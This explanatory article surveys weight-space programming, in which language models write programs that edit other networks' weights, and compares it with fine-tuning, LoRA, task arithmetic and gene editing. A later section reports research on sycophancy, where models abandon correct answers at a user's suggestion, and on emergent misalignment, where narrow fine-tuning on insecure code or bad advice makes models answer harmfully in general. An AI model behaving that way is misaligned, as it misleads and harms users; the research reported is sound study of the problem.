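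It is less clear how much the edit added. Editing the weights can't give a network a new output, so the controller must already have had one that drives the car backwards. The edit made the network use that output at the right moment.

### How a weight program works

The broadest evidence comes from WeightCode, the method that Li and colleagues used to add the verb "jump" to a translation network. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't choose the new weights one by one. It writes a program p that computes them:

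```
W′ = p(W, I)
```

W is the trained network's weights, and I is the program's information about the task, such as a rule, a few demonstrations or some labeled pictures. The program can run the network and measure its activations, but it can't use gradients.

Opus could have up to eight drafts of an edit checked on labeled data it never saw. Each check returned S_new, the number of inputs of the new kind that the edit fixed minus the number it broke, and S_old, the same count for ordinary inputs. For image classifiers, Li and colleagues discarded every draft with S_old below −20 on 4,000 pictures and kept the remaining draft with the highest sum of S_new and S_old. For example, they would discard a draft with S_new = 900 and S_old = −60 and keep one with 700 and −10, even though the first has the higher sum. If no draft met the limit, the network stayed unchanged.

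A session took between 30 and 130 minutes and usually cost 5 to 13 dollars.

### A new verb with 257 weights

The edit that raised accuracy on commands with "jump" from 0 to 99.8 percent changed 128 numbers in the word's vector, 128 in the output row for the jumping action, and one constant. It left the weights of all the layers in between unchanged.

Each half of the edit does little on its own. Accuracy stayed at zero with only the new vector and reached 26.9 percent with only the new output row.

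A small example shows why the edit needs both. Suppose that "walk", "look" and "run" reach the last layer as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that the output row for each action equals the vector for its verb. The edit makes "jump" the average of the three, so it arrives as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), provided that the layers in between preserve the average. The three old actions then tie, and the network writes one of them. Adding the row (½, ½, ½) for the jumping action breaks the tie:

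| Verb in the command | Highest score of an old action | Score of the jumping action |
|---|---|---|
| walk, look or run | 1 | 0.5 |
| jump | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The new action has the highest score only where the old ones tie, so commands with the old verbs are translated as before. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the real network. With the new vector alone, the network translated "jump" as walking, looking or running, and its activations for "jump" lay in the middle of those for the three verbs.

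Fine-tuning on the same 64 old commands and the single example of "jump" gained at most 1.2 points. Fine-tuning on a full set of commands generated from the grammar reached 99.6 percent, but changed 152,718 weights, almost 600 times as many as the edit. Some of the generated commands were also in the test, which favours fine-tuning. So training can install this function too if someone first turns the rule into examples.

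A second language task was harder. The network could follow "around left" but had not been trained on "around right". The program found the difference between the network's own vectors for right and left turns and wrote it into the attention layers. This edit changed 25,056 weights and raised accuracy from 17.6 to 89.6 percent. Training on generated commands reached 100 percent.

### A pickup action from eight demonstrations

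BabyAI is a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. Li and colleagues used a network that had learned to go to a named object and never used its output for picking things up. Opus received eight demonstrations of the instruction "pick up" and 64 steps from the old task. Its program made three changes:

1. It copied the vectors for "go" and "to" into those for "pick" and "up", so the agent walks to the object as it did before.

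2. It turned dead neurons, which were never active, into a detector for the moment when the agent faces an object of the right colour and type. The detector raises the score of the pickup action.

3. It added a second detector that stops the agent from pushing forward into an object in its way.

Success at picking up objects rose from 0 to 98.4 percent, and success on the old task changed by 0.4 percentage points. The edit also worked in 98.9 percent of episodes with objects whose colour and type didn't appear in the demonstrations, so the program had not just stored eight cases.

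Li and colleagues also wrote the three parts as an ordinary rule outside the network and used it to predict whether the edited network would succeed or fail. The predictions were right in all 2,000 episodes they tried, which is good evidence that the edit was deliberate. None of the fine-tuning methods they had chosen for comparison met the limit on damage to the old task. Training only the word vectors and the output layer to imitate the demonstrations did meet it, but reached only 1.1 percent.

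The network could already walk to the object, which is most of the task. The detectors are new, though they use information about colours, types and positions that the network already received.

### Gates that open on noisy pictures

The best-tested edit made an image classifier more robust to noise. The classifier is a small vision transformer with 3.7 million weights. It cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a token. It sorts ordinary pictures into ten classes with 89 percent accuracy, but accuracy falls to 36 percent under strong random pixel noise. Opus received 64 labeled noisy pictures and 64 labeled clean ones.

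Opus found that noise shifts the patches' vectors by a similar amount in a similar direction. Its program adds noise to the clean pictures, measures the shift, and looks for neurons that do almost nothing on clean pictures. It frees two of these neurons by adding their average output to the layer's constant, as in mean ablation, and rewrites them as a gate:

```
g(z) = GELU( k(dᵀz − t) ) − GELU( k(dᵀz − t) − K )
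```

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, z is the vector for a patch, and d is the direction that indicates noise. The threshold t sets where the gate starts to open, k sets how steeply it opens, and K is its highest value. Each GELU term is one neuron. With ReLU in place of GELU, and with k = 2, t = 3 and K = 4, the gate works like this:

| dᵀz | First neuron | Second neuron | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
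| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The gate stays at zero for clean patches and stops growing above a certain noise level. If the output weights subtract a quarter of the measured shift for each unit of g, a fully open gate removes the whole shift and no more. The program added two more gates in later layers.

The edit that stopped Qwen's loops could only add up activations the layer already computed. In this edit, the program also rewrote the neurons' input weights, so the layer now computes whether a patch looks noisy, which it did not compute before.

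The gate in the first of the three edited layers opened on 99.5 percent of noisy patches and 0.5 percent of clean ones. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose to 68 percent, and accuracy on clean pictures rose by a tenth of a point. To find out what caused the gain, Li and colleagues altered the edit and tried other ways of building it. The net gain in the table is the change in accuracy on noisy pictures plus the change on clean ones:

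| Version of the edit | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|
| As the program wrote it | 31.8 |
| First gate removed | 10.1 |
| All three gates removed | 0 |
| Gates held open for every picture | 19.4 |
| First gate moved to two random neurons in its layer | 31.9 |
| A correction for every input, with no gate | 7.2 |
| Gradient training of the same 3,846 weights | 3.6 |
| Program written without seeing the weights or outputs | 10.8 |

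Removing the gates eliminates the gain, so the gates cause it. Holding them open lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5 points, and by 15.5 points for the worst class, so opening them selectively protects the old function. The choice of neurons to carry the gate makes little difference. A program that Opus wrote without access to the network's weights or outputs produced only a third of the gain, so information about this particular network was important.

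The matching edit for low-contrast pictures is less impressive as a new computation. It multiplied part of the first layer's filters by 1.45, which only makes the network more sensitive to faint differences, and added a gated correction. The multiplication alone gained 11 points, and the full edit gained 18. Here, a program written without seeing the weights also gained 11 points.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

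Li and colleagues compared the image programs with eight kinds of fine-tuning. These included training all the weights, only the last layer, only a low-rank change, and all the weights with a penalty for drifting from the original. Each method got the same 128 labeled pictures, eight settings to try, eight checks and the same limit on clean errors. The table gives net gains in points, with both sessions for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other rows show the first session on each network:

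| Network and fault | Program | Best fine-tuning, same limit | Best fine-tuning, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, noise | 32.8 | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| Small vision transformer, low contrast | 16.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes, noise | 35.2 | 9.5 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes, low contrast | 21.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, noise | 10.5 and 17.6 | 8.7 | not tested |
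| ResNet-18, ImageNet, low contrast | 8.8 and 14.3 | 3.4 | not tested |

The programs beat fine-tuning in every row under the same limit, but the limit accounts for much of their advantage. Without it, fine-tuning comes close in two rows and wins one, but loses about 2 points of accuracy on clean pictures. More data also helps fine-tuning. On the small transformer, fine-tuning matched the noise program within the limit once it had 4,096 noisy pictures and as many clean ones, 64 times what Opus received.

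Opus also had the advantage of extensive knowledge about images. The researchers didn't tell it what was wrong with the pictures, but it identified the type of noise and estimated its strength almost exactly. Knowing the noise doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Even when the researchers used the true noise formula to generate unlimited noisy pictures for fine-tuning, none of the fine-tuning settings met the limit on errors on clean pictures.

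The programs also vary a good deal. In ten sessions on small vision transformers, eight programs beat the best fine-tuning within the limit, but only five met the standard for success the researchers had set in advance. The five noise programs gained between 12.2 and 32.8 points. Fine-tuning would easily beat some of them if it were allowed to lose more clean accuracy.

An edit can lower accuracy on damaged pictures as well as clean ones. Li and colleagues tested the small transformer on 25 kinds and strengths of picture damage. The noise program lowered accuracy on none of them, while the best fine-tuning for noise lowered it on six. The contrast program lowered accuracy on 12, including every test with noise, compared with two for fine-tuning. Raising the filters' sensitivity also makes the network more sensitive to noise. Precision therefore varies from edit to edit, and writing a program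 doesn't guarantee it.

### Copying an edit to another network

The programs' edits lost almost all their effect when Li and colleagues copied them into independently trained networks. One reason is that training doesn't put neurons in any fixed order.

Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favor either order, and the random starting weights determine which one results. Neuron 2 may respond to vertical edges in one network and to red in another, so strengthening it would affect the two networks differently. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) mentions that researchers who build networks to process other networks' weights design them to respect this symmetry.

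The networks may differ in more than the order of their neurons. Li and colleagues matched each new network's neurons to the original's by comparing their activations on 2,048 pictures, and copied the edits to the matching neurons. The noise edit still gained nothing, compared with 28 points when its program was rerun, and the contrast edit gained 4 points, compared with 17. The same computation can be spread differently across the neurons of two networks, in which case no reordering makes the networks equal.

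A rerun program can also edit different places. On one of the five new networks, the noise program put its gates in layers 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 6. The threshold of the first gate ranged from −7.0 to −11.3. Copying did work between networks that started from the same pretrained weights and so still had their neurons in much the same places. These copied edits kept 96 and 87 percent of the gain from rerunning.

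Fine-tuning recipes, like programs, can be reused on a new network. The best recipes kept 89 and 98 percent of their gains, though these gains were smaller to begin with.

### Adding a second edit

Editing the same network twice can damage the first edit, because a program chooses neurons that look idle. Li and colleagues installed the noise gates and then ran a contrast program that Opus had written for the original network. The program looked for neurons that do nothing on clean pictures. The two neurons of the first noise gate fit that description because the gate opens only on noisy pictures, so the program overwrote them. The network then misclassified 1,224 of 4,000 noisy pictures that it had classified correctly before. Overwriting those two neurons accounted for 81 percent of the loss.

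For the same reason, ordinary testing can miss an added function that acts only on unusual inputs.

The problem disappeared when Opus wrote a new program for the edited network. Opus could see the first program, and the checks also counted errors on noisy pictures. In six such sessions, the second edit improved accuracy on low-contrast pictures by 5 to 15 points and changed accuracy on noisy pictures by at most a quarter of a point. None of the six programs changed the first gate. When the contrast edit came first, all six noise programs improved accuracy on noisy pictures by more than 30 points and did almost no harm to the contrast edit.

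These networks received only two edits. An exploratory test applied four edits in a row to an even smaller classifier, with a total allowance of 60 extra errors on 4,000 clean pictures. (Some of the programs used a method close to gradients, so this test falls outside the main rules.) The first two edits used up the allowance, and the last two improved their targets by less than a point each. The small side effects of even careful edits can add up and leave little room for later ones.

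### Prompt examples written into the weights

A language model can often do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* tested whether an edit can make the examples unnecessary in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million weights. The six test tasks included translating words into French and adding 7 to a number. Before the edit, the model got almost nothing right without examples and averaged 89.3 percent with 16 examples in the prompt.

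The editors were four leading language models, and each received the same 16 examples. Nobody told them how in-context learning works, but in 89 of 138 runs they used the same main idea. They measured how the examples change the residual stream at the last token of the prompt:

```
v = average of (stream with examples − stream without examples)
```

They then wrote v into the weights. The sparsest edits give a nearly silent neuron input weights that make it fire on the prompt's format, and output weights equal to v. The neuron adds v whenever a prompt ends in the expected way, so the later layers receive roughly what they would have received after 16 examples. The typical edit by Claude Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 weights, or 0.002 percent of the model.

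Fable's edits, which averaged 88.5 percent, therefore triggered skills the model's weights already had, as the prompt used to do, rather than adding new ones. The neuron's design also explains the drop to 13 percent under a new wording, because a neuron that detects one format doesn't activate in another. When the researchers told an editor that the test would use four wordings and showed it all four, average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32 to 78 percent. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

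Some of the success came from the editors' own knowledge. They added word pairs of their own, which in some runs covered nearly all the hidden test questions. When editors could use only the 16 examples, Fable scored 79.5 percent on the first set of examples, while the fine-tuning methods scored 85.5 to 87.5 percent. The published averages also leave out runs that the editor didn't finish. With those included, the average for Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 90.4 to 80.5 percent, below fine-tuning.

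The clearest case of a new computation in a language model comes from a variant in which Gemini 4 Argon received a description of each task and a list of questions without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that work digit by digit and were right on every number in a set it had not seen. A fact edit can't provide a procedure like this. But each circuit changed about ten million weights and severely damaged the rest of the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary text to 34 in one case and 752,686 in the other. The second figure is worse than guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

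When a task had no rule, Gemini could only store answers one by one. On antonyms, capitals and French, accuracy was between 0 and 17 percent for questions whose answers had not been stored.

### Notation and emotions

An edit can sometimes raise a score several-fold without installing a new function. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model trained for mathematics. The first task was solving differential equations, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference. Changing at most 0.0084 percent of the weights raised BLEU by 24 to 32 percent on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another.

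The edit did not make the model's solutions correct more often. The model already solved about 90 percent of these equations, but it wrote the formulas in a different style from the reference answers, and the edit changed that style. Koltcov and colleagues knew this only because they had substituted each solution back into its equation. The agent never saw the results of that test.

The second task was to choose which of seven emotions a short comment expressed. The score was macro-F1, an average over the seven emotions that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The original model scored 0.10, and the edited models scored between 0.40 and 0.45 in three runs. Part of the gain came from the model giving valid answers more often, but Koltcov and colleagues found that this doesn't explain all of it, so the model also got better at sorting comments.

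An ordinary statistical method did about as well once the agent had shown where to apply it. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the labeled comments and wrote it into the rows of weights that the agent had chosen, which gave a score of 0.42. A linear classifier only adds up activations that the network already computes, so the network had the information about emotions before the edit but lacked a good connection from it to the seven words.

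### How new the functions are

The WeightCode networks had not shown the added behaviours before the edit, and several of the new computations, such as the gates and the object detector, are real additions too. Li and colleagues also controlled the old functions much more tightly than most researchers do. But all their networks are small, with at most 11.7 million weights, and none is a general-purpose language model. They name larger language models as a next step.

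Their edits could change up to 20 percent of a network's weights, and not all of them were small. The edit for "jump" was tiny, and the noise gates used 0.1 percent of the small transformer, but the first noise program for ImageNet changed more than 2.1 million weights, or 18 percent of the network.

Checks on labeled data help in choosing a good edit, but they don't supply most of its content. If they did, the method might be a slow form of training. Choosing one of eight drafts supplies only three bits of information. The numbers that each check returns also help Opus improve the next draft, but they can't specify thousands of weights. In one session, Opus got no pictures and no checks, only a sentence asking for robustness to this kind of noise. Its program still gained 15 points on the small transformer, almost half as much as in the full session.

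A more serious limit is that the edits depend on existing representations. The edits for "jump" and for picking things up both rely on abilities the networks already had. Li and colleagues tested two cases where they had found nothing suitable to build on.

In one, a small network performed eight operations on strings of symbols, and Opus had to add a ninth from a table of symbol replacements. The program put a mark in the residual stream whenever the new operation appeared, and turned 16 little-used neurons in the last layer into a lookup table. The new operation was right every time on strings of the usual length and 93 percent of the time on longer ones, and the old operations kept working perfectly. But when a command combined the new operation with an old one, only 6 percent of the answers were right, probably because no layer comes after the lookup table to process its result. Fine-tuning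 on examples generated from the same replacement table reached 100 percent on combinations too, but lowered accuracy on the old operations by 0.2 points.

In the other case, an image classifier had to recognize five new classes from five labeled pictures of each. The network's activations hardly distinguished four of them from classes it already knew. A simple standard method, which builds the output row for a new class directly from the activations of its five pictures, got 21.7 percent of the new pictures right, and Opus's program got 17.2 percent. This fits the attempts to make a vision-language model read Arabic handwriting, where no edit supplied the missing skill either. A new output row can only use distinctions that the earlier layers already make, and none of Opus's programs changed those layers so that they could tell the classes apart.

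## Does training add functions more precisely than direct editing?

Gradient training can add a wider range of functions than direct editing can, but it isn't reliably more precise. It has taught small models to read Arabic handwriting, a task at which every direct edit failed. But training corrects only the errors that show up on its examples, and it can change the rest of the model in unintended ways.

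### What the gradient supplies

For every weight, the gradient gives the direction in which to move it and how strongly the loss depends on it. Take a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4. It outputs 2, and the right output is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative for each weight is the error times that weight's input, and one step of size 0.04 fixes the answer:

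```
gradient     = (2 − 5) × (3, 4)              = (−9, −12)
new weights  = (2, −1) − 0.04 × (−9, −12)    = (2.36, −0.52)
new output   = 3 × 2.36 − 4 × 0.52           = 5
```

In a deep network, the same calculation runs backwards from the output through all the layers. It gives the derivatives for all the weights and takes as much computation as a few ordinary runs. An editor finding them by trial and error would have to nudge one weight at a time, which would take 752 million runs for the language part of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

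The step also changed the output for the input (3, 7), which used to give a total of −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and now gives 3.44. The gradient was computed from one example and contains no information about any other input, so training protects old behaviour only as far as the data or the loss covers it.

### Whether an editor can do without it

Sceptics of direct editing argue that the only way to get the information in a gradient is to compute the gradient or something equivalent. That computation needs feedback on how well the network does on particular inputs, and they think it is unrealistic to expect anyone to predict good weight changes without feedback. Even if an editor could, they argue, fine-tuning would probably take fewer resources, because brute computing power has usually beaten careful design in AI. Supporters compare the problem to protein folding, where AI programs predict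 the final shape without simulating the physical forces step by step. A program might similarly learn to predict the results of weight edits, and then write new circuits directly.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the sceptics were wrong about gradients but mostly right about feedback. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports that four editors working without gradients produced finished edits that averaged between 88.5 and 93.0 percent on six simple tasks. Four kinds of gradient training on the same 16 examples averaged between 86.5 and 88.2 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the editors also used their own knowledge, and when limited to the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 81.0 percent.

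That knowledge can even replace the feedback. In another version of the test, Gemini got the 16 questions without their answers, plus one sentence describing the task. Ordinary fine-tuning can't start without answers, but Gemini wrote its own, and its finished edits scored 94 percent on questions it hadn't seen (83 percent with unfinished runs included). An editor can't always supply the missing information, though. On WEBench, Astra solved every task that the weights alone determined, and most of the tasks it failed depended on photographs it had never seen.

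The base model could already do these tasks with examples in the prompt, so the editors mostly had to measure a shift in activations and write it into the model. For two tasks on a model with about seven billion weights, Gemini went further. It worked out the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and wrote rules for a word's length and last letter into the weights. The edited model scored 100 percent on word length and 99 percent on last letter, compared with 53 and 78 percent after fine-tuning and 86 and 69 percent with examples in the prompt. The edits were large, changing 7.1 and 2.7 billion weights. On a model twice the size, the edit for word length scored only 16 percent.

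Editing can also be combined with training. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its developers kept adding inputs and changing its design. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) describe in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* how they moved the trained weights into each new version. To do this, they needed to know which weights each input feature interacts with. They could determine this from gradients, but simple logical bookkeeping gave the same answer 24 times faster. In a test that added 12 features for each character, 98.7 percent of the weights carried over. The network's structure was enough to determine where the new weights belonged, but finding useful values for them took further training.

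### Thirteen trained numbers

Trained changes can be very compact. The most common way to make them so is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

```
W′ = W + BA      B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns
```

For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-r update with r = 8 has 16,384 trained numbers instead of 1,048,576. With r = 1, the result is a rank-one edit whose two vectors come from gradients.

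Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix only along its own two strongest input and output directions:

```
W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ
```

U, Σ and V describe those directions, the P's are fixed random matrices, and training sets only the numbers v, which many matrices share. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent. (Thirteen is the number of values that training chose. The change itself spreads over whole matrices.)

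The gain on GSM8K depends on the starting point. In a second experiment, which trained on harder problems, the score for the unchanged model comes from other researchers and is 88.2 percent:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

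The improvement on school problems may be 15 points or fewer than 4. The harder tests are more convincing, because there, training only 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight.

Twenty-six bytes can store only 26 letters of plain text, which is too little for a method of solving word problems, so nearly everything the trained model uses must have been in its weights already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and training only had to change the style, for example towards longer answers. This is consistent with the results of random search near pretrained weights and with the repair of Qwen's loops.

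The kind of training matters too. When the same 13 numbers were trained by imitating written solutions, the score reached only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues explain that imitation trains the model to reproduce every word of a solution, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. A tiny update can hold the information from the rewards but not from the written solutions. Their tests cover only mathematics. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

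### Old mechanisms and new ones

Whether training creates abilities or only brings them out depends on what the model could do beforehand. If a model solves a problem on average once in 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 92 percent for 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make those rare successes common by rewarding them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which trained models did much better on the first attempt, but the original models often caught up when given enough attempts.

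In other experiments that Qu cites, models that had learned two functions f and g separately learned the combination f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning, then used it in new settings. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some of the models could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because no complete solution ever turned up in training to earn a reward. After a modest amount of direct teaching on combinations, reinforcement learning produced large gains. If a model can't carry out the individual steps either, Qu recommends teaching those first. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly proposes testing whether a method extends what a model can do or only changes how often the model does what it already could.

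Researchers have also compared models' internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how a model tracks entities in a text. The original circuit remained in three fine-tuned models and did the same job, with some extra components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used bad training data to corrupt the mechanism for another language task. A little retraining on good data restored the original mechanism.

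Wang, Hu and colleagues object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) that these studies picked tasks that models could already do fairly well. They instead chose five kinds of arithmetic problem on which the original models did badly. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components. In that sense, training built something new from existing components. The size of the difference is less certain, because the method counts only the top 5 percent of connections as part of the circuit, so a small change in a connection's score can move it in or out.

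### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can strengthen an existing mechanism as a side effect. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a different one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this behavior largely to a few attention heads that exist before any assistant training. They fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a suggestion. In chat format, the model then abandoned correct answers about as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect.

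Emergent misalignment is a more alarming case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that safety-trained models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Later researchers got the same result with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it by making models unlearn their refusals in a single subject (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*).

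A likely reason is that many different weight changes fit the training examples. One makes the model give bad advice only about finance, and another makes it harmful in general. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the general change is easier for training to reach and more stable. They tried to get a narrower change by varying how the step size rose and fell during training. No schedule gave clearly safer behaviour at the same training loss, and in most of their runs, models that learned the narrow task better were more misaligned. Some of the damage may also come from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, in this case from safety training.

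Harmful training tends to spread most to prompts that the original model represents much like the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the original model's activations for 822 test prompts and those for the harmful training data. Across 12 experiments, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers after training averaged −0.73. (They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer, which probably makes the link look stronger.) Rewriting harmful advice as computer code, with the same content, cut the misalignment roughly in half. A rank-one edit also affects other inputs, most strongly those that resemble the edited one.

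The misalignment produced by narrow training is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent correction came largely from a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could shift the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Narrow training still produced misalignment, so the result casts doubt only on how long the change lasts.

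Direct edits can also affect tasks they weren't meant to change, although WeightCode's programs beat fine-tuning under a strict limit on damage. Gemini's edits to Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced the model's ability to learn the other five tasks from examples by 13 points on average, and two of the edits that reduced it changed only 4,478 weights.

### Adding and subtracting trained changes

Once someone has trained a model on a task, the change itself becomes something to edit with. Task arithmetic subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and calls the difference a task vector, τ. An editor can then add several of these to the original model, or subtract one:

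```
τ = W_tuned − W
add two abilities:    W′ = W + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)
remove a behaviour:   W′ = W − λτ
```

If training on one task changes two weights by (0.3, 0) and training on another changes them by (0, −0.4), the sum preserves both changes. If the second change were (−0.3, −0.4), it would cancel the first. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes nearly perpendicular task vectors as critical for addition. Even then, the combined model can behave unexpectedly because a network's layers interact.

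*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced the method, reported that adding several task vectors to a model made it do well on all the tasks, and that subtracting one made a model produce less toxic text or forget a task while keeping its other abilities. But the usual tests for additions and removals are not equally demanding. According to *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), a model must keep at least 95 percent of its performance on one control task after a removal, while after an addition it must do well on every task at once.

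Adding a task also seems to depend more on interactions between weights than removing one does. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations, in which changes to different weights can't interact. These approximations were better than the full models at removing tasks but clearly less accurate after adding them. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proved for simple classification tasks that addition works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and that subtraction works when they are unrelated or opposed. The proof doesn't guarantee that subtraction will work when the behaviour being removed overlaps with a useful one.

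Both operations depend on abilities learned through training. Adding French requires first fine-tuning a copy of the model on French, and removing toxic text requires first training a copy to produce it. The copies must also start from the same pretrained weights, for the same reason that WeightCode's edits failed when copied into separately trained networks.

### One flaw, three repairs

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (November 2026), Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen compared training and two kinds of direct editing on the same fault in OmniLearned. This network classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They set it to accept 80 percent of the jets that come from W bosons. When they added to each jet one photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum, which should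 make almost no difference, the network accepted only 54 percent.

The fault came from the training data. One of the simulated datasets contained very weak neutral particles and another did not, so the network learned to tell the datasets apart by these particles. A single weak photon made it treat a jet as coming from the wrong dataset.

For the fine-tuning repair, the researchers trained low-rank changes with a loss that penalized both the reaction to weak particles and changes to other behaviour. For the second repair, they found three attention heads that read the weak particles, used sparse autoencoders to find the direction each head relied on, and removed those directions. For the third, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and up to 50 queries, but no gradients. Most of its edits built a small detector for weak neutral particles early in the network and then hid those particles from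 the attention layers.

| Repair | Share of the fault left | W jets accepted (%) | Response to real changes in a jet | Free numbers in the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing three directions | 0.11 | 78 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Opus (median of three runs) | 0.05 | 79 | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Filtering the input | 0.01 | 79 | 1 | 0 |

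Opus best preserved the network's response to real changes, such as a wider or more energetic jet. The smallest edit, which removed only three directions, harmed that response the most. Fine-tuning was precise only because the researchers had restricted it. When they let it change the whole body of the network and the classifier, the response fell to 0.42, even though the loss was meant to protect it. Changing the weights wasn't necessary, because deleting the weak particles from the input works better than any of the repairs, as the last row shows.

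The comparison isn't quite even because, in the runs shown, Opus could look up the correct output for any jet, while fine-tuning used a loss that the researchers designed by hand and that also targeted a second fault. When Opus had only a description of the fault, its edited models were almost three times as far from the correct outputs as when it could look up the outputs. With the exact rule for which particles to ignore, they came slightly closer than with the outputs alone. As in the language experiments, information about the goal mattered more than gradients.

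On two larger versions of the network, with about 60 million and 400 million weights, fine-tuning and Opus each left at most 5 percent of the fault and kept at least 95 percent of the response to real changes. Removing directions left 35 and 58 percent of the fault, respectively, because more heads were involved in reading weak particles.

The researchers also tested parts of the network that none of the repairs had targeted. They trained a new output on the small network to estimate a jet's mass. One weak photon shifted its estimate by 10.6 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass) before the repairs, by 5.0 after fine-tuning, and by 1.1 after either kind of direct edit. But fine-tuning repaired the part that generates new jets at all three network sizes, while two of Opus's three edits to the medium network left that part's fault fully in place.

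## How far does the comparison with genetic engineering hold?

Genetic engineering is a fairly good comparison for working out what to change in a network, but a poor one for making the change. Geneticists can disable a gene without knowing much about it, can sometimes restore an ability that an organism has stopped using, and have great trouble adding a trait that depends on many parts. People who edit networks have had a similar experience. But a geneticist has to get each change into living cells and wait for the result, while anyone with a copy of a network can set any weight to any value and start testing at once.

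### Knocking out a gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule built from four kinds of unit called bases. Most genes that people edit contain the instructions for a protein. The cell reads these instructions three bases at a time, and each triplet either adds one building block to the protein or marks its end.

The usual editing tool, CRISPR–Cas9, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen sequence. The tool only makes the cut, and the cell then joins the broken ends itself. If the ends don't fit, the cell may remove or add a few bases before joining them, as *Recent Advances in CRISPR/Cas Technologies for Biological Discovery, Therapeutics, and Diagnostics* explains. A sentence of three-letter words shows the effect:

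```
original              THE CAT SAW THE DOG
one letter lost       THE ATS AWT HED OG
three letters lost    THE SAW THE DOG
```

Cells read a gene's protein-coding sequence three bases at a time, so adding or removing a number of bases that isn't a multiple of three garbles everything after the change. Removing three bases leaves the rest readable. Three of the 64 possible triplets end a protein, so if the garbled triplets are roughly random, a false ending turns up after about 21 of them on average.

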